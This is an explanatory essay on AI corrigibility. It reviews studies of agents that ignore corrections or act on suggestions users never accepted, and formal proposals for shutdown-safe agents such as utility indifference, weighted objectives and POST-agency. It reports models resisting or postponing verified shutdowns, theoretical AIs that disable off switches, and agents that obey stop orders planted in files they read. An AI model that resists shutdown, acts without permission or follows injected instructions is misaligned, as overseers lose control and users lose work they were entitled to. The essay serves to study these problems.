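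The 45.7% includes demands to undo something, reports that the code still crashes, and corrections, such as telling the agent that it changed the wrong file. It also includes changes of mind, such as deciding halfway through to skip the tests, so it doesn't mean that the agent was wrong nearly half of the time. The figure is approximate because a language model labelled the prompts, and its labels for whether the user was pushing back matched people's on 79 of 100 prompts.

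The agent does not necessarily ask too rarely, because a programmer can often undo a bad edit quickly and may prefer an agent that tries something to one that keeps asking. This reasoning doesn't apply to sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Many users also stepped in before the agent had changed any code. The command that ends its planning mode made up 0.1% of all its tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

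What happens after a correction is harder to measure. In one session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting although the user corrected it several times, and it never checked its assumption about which setting mattered. In another, a user asked the agent to change a README file, but it began installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Most sessions went better than these. A language model rated the sessions for success, and 87.5% scored at least 50 out of 100, which suggests that most corrections eventually worked. But the data include only sessions that end with the user saving some code, so users who gave up in frustration are probably missing. The developers in the data are also early adopters of a new logging tool.

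### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these into 23 categories, then asked 73 experienced users whether they had met such failures themselves. Each person judged five of the categories.

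| The agent | Reddit reports | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 11 of 17 |
| Sounded surer than it should have | 237 | 13 of 17 |
| Gave in to the user despite contrary evidence | 90 | 15 of 17 |
| Flattered or apologised too much | 89 | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 5 of 17 |

Cases where the assistant gave in despite the evidence made up only 1.4% of the Reddit reports, yet nearly everyone who judged that category had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, the number of reports had almost no relation to how many raters had experienced the failure. People may not bother to post about an assistant that agrees with them too readily. With at most 17 raters per category, the survey can't give precise rates either, but both unwarranted certainty and unwarranted agreement seem to be familiar to people who use agents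 a lot.

An agent may apologise without changing its behaviour. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times, but remained stuck in a loop.

Other common complaints were that the agent ignored an explicit instruction (863 reports) or departed from an agreed or expected way of working (763). Users also reported 276 cases of an agent taking a serious step without asking, and 81 of an agent asking when it should have gone ahead. Users usually can't tell why an agent ignored an instruction. It may have lost track of the instruction, misread it, or decided that the user would be better off if it didn't comply, and only the last resembles the ice-cream AI.

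In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious cases, in which some of their own agents had acted outside their instructions during tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of the OpenAI cases and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. That explanation doesn't involve a mistaken belief about what people wanted, and attributing any of the other cases to such a belief would need similar evidence.

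Mittal and colleagues also searched for papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar activity on each type of failure. They found the most on miscalibrated confidence, 23 items, but none of these studied agents doing work on a user's behalf.

### What a good explanation adds

Agents can use objections. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer, and counted a task as reliably solved only if the agent succeeded three times out of three. They tried several ways of making the task clearer, including rewriting the instructions beforehand to state what would count as success, and letting the agent try again after a failure, up to five times, with or without an explanation of what had gone wrong.

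| Tasks solved three times out of three | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Explanations helped all three models more than extra attempts alone did, and they helped Kimi most. This is a good reason to tell an agent what is wrong instead of just saying "no". For GPT-5 and Claude, clear instructions at the start worked about as well as retrying without an explanation.

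Some of the original instructions could reasonably be read in several ways, but the test accepted only one. The feedback was therefore partly about what the user wanted, and the agents used it. But the "user" was a language model with information about how the test judged success, and it gave feedback only after a real failure. Unlike the ice-cream AI, the agents had no particular reason to suspect that the user was confused.

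### When the user objects to the AI's view of what they want

A model has to treat users as prone to error before it can discount their objections the way the ice-cream AI does. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found that the language models of the time assumed people were more rational than they are. A model like that would tend to take a request at face value, including a late-night request for cigarettes from someone who is trying to quit. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may represent human error more accurately. If so, they could give better advice, but they would also have more grounds for overruling people.

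A model also has to recognise what you believe. Suppose you tell a robot gardener to leave the pear tree alone because you wrongly believe your grandmother planted it. To predict whether you would change your mind, the robot has to understand that you believe this. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports research finding that language models may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs. That study concerned beliefs about facts, but a model with this weakness would also be bad at judging which of your objections rest on a mistake.

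The most direct evidence about users' wishes comes from a study of personal agents, AI assistants that remember past conversations and act for their users. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether these agents can distinguish what a user agreed to from what the agent merely suggested. In one example, the assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and moves on without responding in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

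Chen and colleagues gave credit only if an agent got both versions right. Across four models and six memory set-ups, including one with no memory, the agents got 0% to 23% of the pairs right. Agents that could read the complete conversation still got only 3% to 14% right, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. Some failures are harmless, since an agent that always asks fails every pair. But in other cases, agents acted without permission. With one memory system, the model Qwen carried out 26% of the suggestions the user had ignored. When the researchers added the text of the suggestions to its memory, without saying whether the user had accepted them, the share rose to 53%.

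The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a suggestion of their own that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

This example shows how an agent can become falsely certain before anyone objects, which makes a later objection less effective. It doesn't test how an agent responds to an objection, because nobody objects in it. Suppose an AI is undecided about whether you want sales pitches declined. It thinks that people who want this are 50 times as likely as others to confirm it. It also thinks that 30% of the people who want pitches declined would still complain about a declined pitch, while people who don't want this would always complain. You ignored its suggestion, and now you complain.

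| What the AI has stored | Confidence before you complain | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| You ignored the suggestion | 50% | 23% |
| You confirmed the suggestion | 98% | 94% |

The first row is based on the assumption that ignoring the suggestion gives no evidence of what you want. With the false record, the AI keeps declining your pitches after you complain because it has counted its own suggestion as evidence from you. Its human model is the same in both rows.

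Such mistakes are easy to make in real conversations. In a large collection of chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if they agreed. The agents they tested responded in much the same way whether users had implicitly accepted a proposal or not taken it up.

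The study comes closer to testing objections when users agree to a suggestion but limit it, for instance by wanting sales pitches declined only while they are on holiday. The agents both acted within the limit and asked outside it in at most 43% of pairs. This fits the earlier finding by Dey and colleagues that models often wrote an unsuitable reply after a simulated user revised a preference.

Both studies used invented users, and neither shows whether a language model would explain away a clear objection as the ice-cream AI does. To test this, researchers could give a model the same truthful objection in two matched conversations, one of which includes earlier evidence that the user misstates their tastes. They could then check whether the model overrules the user only in that conversation, and how strong an objection must be before the model accepts it.

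The failures that Chen and colleagues found can be at least partly fixed. When they told the model DeepSeek which suggestions the user had accepted, and let it reason before acting, it got 73% of the pairs right, compared with 7% when it had only the text of the suggestions. They also built an add-on for existing agents that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and when it applies. Fixed rules check any action with serious consequences against this record before the agent takes it. With one memory system, the add-on reduced unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek. The check can still fail if the record is wrong, but the rules don't depend on how sure the model is that it knows what the user wants.

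## Correcting an AI without convincing it

Carey's faulty AI obeyed a hard-coded shutdown order while certain that shutting down was a mistake, but only because it couldn't bypass the switch. Policy mixing also makes a robot follow orders it disagrees with, at least for a trial period. A more capable AI may find ways around such rules, so researchers have looked for designs that give it no reason to try.

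In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must stay corrigible as it rewrites itself, and any AI it builds must be corrigible too.

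"Corrigibility" (2015) gives a reason to doubt that uncertainty about people's preferences would be enough to keep an AI correctable. In its example, programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The AI would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

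They also argued against adding penalties for deception, because an AI that gains from deceiving people will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Paying the AI to stop

In Carey's game, giving the AI no reward for shutting down didn't work, and neither did giving it a large fixed reward. An AI that expects too large a reward may do something alarming to make people press its shutdown button.

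Armstrong's utility indifference, which Carey used in a simple form, instead matches the reward to what the AI expected from carrying on. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI has an ordinary goal, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which scores how well it shuts down. It follows U_N unless someone presses the button. After a press it follows U_S, plus a correction that depends on the action a it took beforehand:

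$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The first term gives the AI the score it would have expected without the press. The second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, so its expected total is the same whether or not you press. If the robot gardener is certain that felling the pear tree is worth +1 to you, that total is 1 either way. Once you have pressed, the correction is fixed, so the robot can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

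This works even when the AI is confident and wrong, because the correction uses the AI's own estimate. If the robot values felling the tree at a million, it adds a million to its own score for stopping. That million exists only in its calculations, so you give up nothing even if the estimate is far too high.

An AI that won't make any effort to prevent a press won't make any effort to keep the button working either. Soares and colleagues imagine one writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort, so the AI leaves that feature out. U_S may include a severe penalty for machines that keep running, but the correction cancels it. The same weakness let a trivial advantage decide whether Carey's AI bypassed its switch.

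The AI also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. Now suppose it can build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the correction gives it the same 10 if the button is pressed. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm can't affect the coin. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it got a bad outcome, so that people would shut it down.

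Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but that the AI's neglect of shutdown in other machines would be harder to fix. Armstrong's own version avoids that neglect, but its AI still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a later safety layer whose agents do have an incentive to protect its key parts. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but leaves open how to limit the damage if an attack on the agent succeeds.

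Any such design also needs to define shutting down. If a robot is sawing down a tree beside a house when you press the button, stopping immediately could leave the tree about to fall on the house. Making everything safe first would require the robot to keep running, and someone has to decide for how long.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate objectives. Deferring to people has the greatest weight, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting irreversible impact and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

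In the one-round game, the AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for permission and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Suppose the task can score anything from −10 to +10, and the weights are 73 for deference, 42 for truth, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting then beats acting by 2 × 73 = 146 points on deference. Acting could gain at most 145 points on the others, made up of 84 for truth, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task. It can't gain any for keeping the switch usable, because waiting already gets the best possible score for that. The gardener's certainty about the pear tree affects only the task score, so the gardener waits however sure it is.

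If the AI waited for your answer and then ignored it, the waiting wouldn't help you. In Nayebi's game the AI can't ignore your answer, because the rules make "off" binding. The theorem therefore shows that the AI will ask and will leave the switch alone, but it assumes that the switch works.

If designers can write the five objectives into the AI exactly, the one-round guarantee is exact too. If the AI has to learn them, Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that it acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible:

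$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Here ε_plan is how far the AI's planning falls short of the best possible, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned scores. C is large if the weights only just satisfy the conditions. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every situation. An AI that has learned deference almost perfectly but gets one unusual case badly wrong could have a tiny average error and still not be covered by the guarantee.

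The theorem for many rounds is weaker than it looks. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much the AI counts the next round relative to this one, and it requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total score in a round. The margin for low impact is always smaller than that objective's weight, w. Three other objectives have larger weights, so B is more than 4w. The condition can therefore hold only if

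$$w > \frac{8w\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma < \tfrac{1}{9}$$

So the theorem, as printed, covers only an AI that gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives this one. With such a low γ, the limit on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. Over ten rounds it grows by a factor of more than 400 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee even when the learning error is tiny.

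Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible and still make people worse off on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the overseer switches the AI off whenever the evidence they have suggests that its action would be worse than shutting down. If you approve the gardener's proposal without listening to it, you will lose the tree even though the gardener defers to you. Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

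Benavoli and colleagues add a shutdown instruction to the assistance game, as part of what the person communicates to the robot. They also argue for non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of a less important good can make up for losing a more important one. Such utilities would rank obedience above the task without anyone having to choose weights.

### An AI with no preference about when it stops

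In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes removing an AI's motive for resisting shutdown, rather than outweighing it, by training the AI to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The gardener would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but it would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, and would choose between them at random.

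Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between an apple and a pear, adding a penny to the pear should make you choose it. Thornley's AI, by contrast, may have no preference between a short run worth 2 and a long run worth 4, and still have none if the long run improves to 5. Because its preferences are incomplete, theorems about shutdown resistance that assume an agent can rank every pair of outcomes don't apply to it.

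Thornley proves that, together with some other conditions, such preferences lead an AI to compare options by adding up how well it expects to do at each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is:

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

Suppose a robot gardener values a one-hour run at 2 and a two-hour run at 4, and you are equally likely to stop it after either. It could padlock its switch, which would lower the value of each run by 0.5 and cut the chance of a one-hour run to 1%. An ordinary robot would fit the padlock, because doing so raises its expected value from 3 to about 3.5. Thornley's robot adds the values of the two runs without weighting them by probability, so making the longer run more likely doesn't raise the total. It leaves the switch alone, because the total is 2 + 4 = 6 without the padlock and 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 with it.

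The argument doesn't depend on whether the robot is right about what you want, but it covers only shutdown. The robot can still strongly prefer a run in which it cuts down your tree to one of the same length in which you persuade it to prune the tree. It may therefore resist being redirected or reprogrammed while it is on, so you would have to switch it off first.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this. Simple agents collected coins in small grids, each containing a button that delayed shutdown. An agent that repeatedly chose the same run length got less reward, and it couldn't remember its earlier choices, so the best it could do was choose at random. The reward for a coin of value c in round i was

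$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

In this formula, a is how many times the agent has already chosen that run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9. With two lengths, if an agent chose the long run in round 1, the formula would multiply its round 2 reward by about 0.95 for choosing the long run again, or by about 1.05 for switching to the short one. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run.

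In grids they hadn't seen before, these agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality between run lengths, depending on the training algorithm. A score of 1 means choosing each length equally often, and 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. The agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen run length than agents with ordinary training. A language model tested on written versions of the grids scored 0.96 for neutrality.

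A revised version of the paper reports a harder test, in which two small language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to a situation it hadn't covered. But in theory these models should never pay, and Cullen and colleagues found that the models still had a 23% to 30% chance of paying after training. An AI that makes many such choices would probably pay at least once.

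Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes agents worse at their work. If an agent can reach one coin in a short run and any number of coins in a longer one, it should nearly always choose the longer run, but a neutral agent chooses the short run half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. They chose that measure because an agent that reliably went for the most coins would have to prefer longer runs, which is what they want to avoid.

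### Training an AI to accept correction

Thorstad also doubts that shutdown resistance is as hard to avoid as the theorems suggest. He gives the example of his dog, who prefers to eat disgusting things off the pavement but prefers to drop them when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

He gives two reasons why it might. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an AI that cares about people's preferences may dislike disobeying them. An AI that thinks you asked out of panic won't be persuaded by the evidence. It could still stop if it dislikes disobedience for its own sake and doesn't first check whether you really meant the order.

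Christiano hopes that training can produce something close to this. On his view, a roughly corrigible AI will help to keep itself corrigible, because it can see that people want to be able to correct it. It would point out its own flaws and help to fix them, so the designers wouldn't have to get everything right at the start. But the AI would still be relying on an estimate of what people want. It could be right that people generally want to stay in control and still be wrongly certain that a particular order is an exception.

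If corrigibility were the AI's only goal, no other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. But it would still have to work out what counts as a correction and who is entitled to give one, and training could leave it confidently wrong about either. It would also have no reason of its own to refuse a harmful order.

AI companies have put some of these ideas into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks a model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, even when it is confident that they are mistaken. The model may argue, and it may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not deceive people or sabotage their work. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model bad values or false beliefs without the model noticing, and that people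 need to be able to trust the model even though they don't have its evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood at the end of 2025, ranks instructions by who gives them and tells models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal of their own.

Written rules help only if training makes models follow them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven models a tool for checking that an order came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. Some carried on after confirming the order was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, the same model took this as a reason to work faster.

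These models mostly gave reasons related to the task, expressed doubts about the order, or gave no reason. That isn't evidence that they thought the operator was wrong about what the operator wanted. But an AI that puts an unfinished task above a verified order to stop is no easier to correct than one that does think this.

### Obeying the wrong order

An AI that obeys against its best judgement will also obey when its judgement is right and the order is mistaken or malicious. Biyani and colleagues found signs of this trade-off. In some tests, they hid an order to stop in a file or database result that the agent read while working, and the right response was to ignore it. The table compares how the models responded to these hidden orders and to direct orders on the same set of command-line tasks.

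| Model | Failed to stop when ordered, with a way to check the sender | Failed to stop when ordered, with no way to check | Stopped because of a hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
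| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models couldn't check who sent an order, the ones that stopped most reliably when they should were mostly also the easiest to stop with a fake order. DeepSeek did fairly well at both stopping when it should and resisting fake orders. Being able to check the sender made six of the seven models more obedient, and Fable 5's failures fell from 23% to none. This suggests that some of the disobedience was reasonable caution about who was giving the order. The hidden orders appeared only in tests without the checking tool, so the results don't show whether the tool would protect models from them.

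Checking the sender doesn't help if the real operator is mistaken or malicious. Designers can limit the harm by making the AI obey orders to stop but not every order to act. A malicious order to stop usually just leaves work unfinished, which is far less harm than a malicious order to act could do. Anthropic's constitution similarly lets a model refuse to help but forbids it to resist shutdown. Stopping can still be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding up a heavy branch.

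Mistaken orders are harder to deal with, because sometimes the AI really does know better. The case for obedience is that designers can't tell in advance which confident AIs are right. Suppose many robot gardeners are 99% sure about felling a pear tree, with the same stakes as before, and their owners judge wrongly 20% of the time. If a robot's confidence is justified, obeying its owner instead of acting alone costs 0.12 on average (0.89 − 0.77). If its evidence supports only 90% confidence, obedience gains 0.62, the difference between asking and felling found earlier for an overconfident robot. Making every robot obey is therefore the better policy if more than about 16% of them are overconfident in this way:

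$$0.62\,r > 0.12\,(1-r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.16$$

Each robot, going by its own beliefs, would still think it should be an exception. Designers can see the risk because they look at the robots from outside.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Ideally, the AI would see itself as its designers do. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that reasons as if it were unfinished, with people outside it trying to complete it and fix mistakes it may not be able to see. If it calculated that some action would be enormously valuable, it would doubt the calculation and check with those people before acting. It would also recognize that it might have predicted their answer wrongly.

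Making an AI uncertain about its goal isn't enough to keep it correctable, because it stops deferring to people once it expects to learn nothing more from them. If a sufficiently advanced AI believes that its programmers' brains contain the information it needs about its goal, it may even take the programmers apart to learn everything it can, and then carry on without them.

The AI would need to doubt its own formula for learning from people. But if it treats that doubt as one more hypothesis, Yudkowsky's earlier objection still applies, because the AI will trust its revised beliefs as firmly as the old ones. The goal described on Arbital is a kind of doubt that the AI doesn't combine with its other hypotheses, but nobody has yet worked out how to specify it formally.

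There may be a fairly simple principle behind getting an AI to accept correction. Human values are complicated and particular to humans, but aliens building an AI, or an AI building another AI, would want it to accept correction for much the same reasons we do. Arbital suggests having an AI imagine that it is prone to various errors and is building a smaller AI, and asking how it would want the smaller one to behave. For example, a robot gardener that might have garbled its instructions to an assistant would presumably want the assistant to stop sawing when told to, even if the assistant was sure it was cutting the right tree.

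An AI might learn this principle from a manageable amount of training, but testing whether it had would be difficult. An AI that applied the principle well while less intelligent than people could interpret it differently once it became more intelligent, and nobody could check that interpretation beforehand. Arbital would therefore use such a principle only as a backup to more specific measures, such as a suspend button that the AI does not want to remove.
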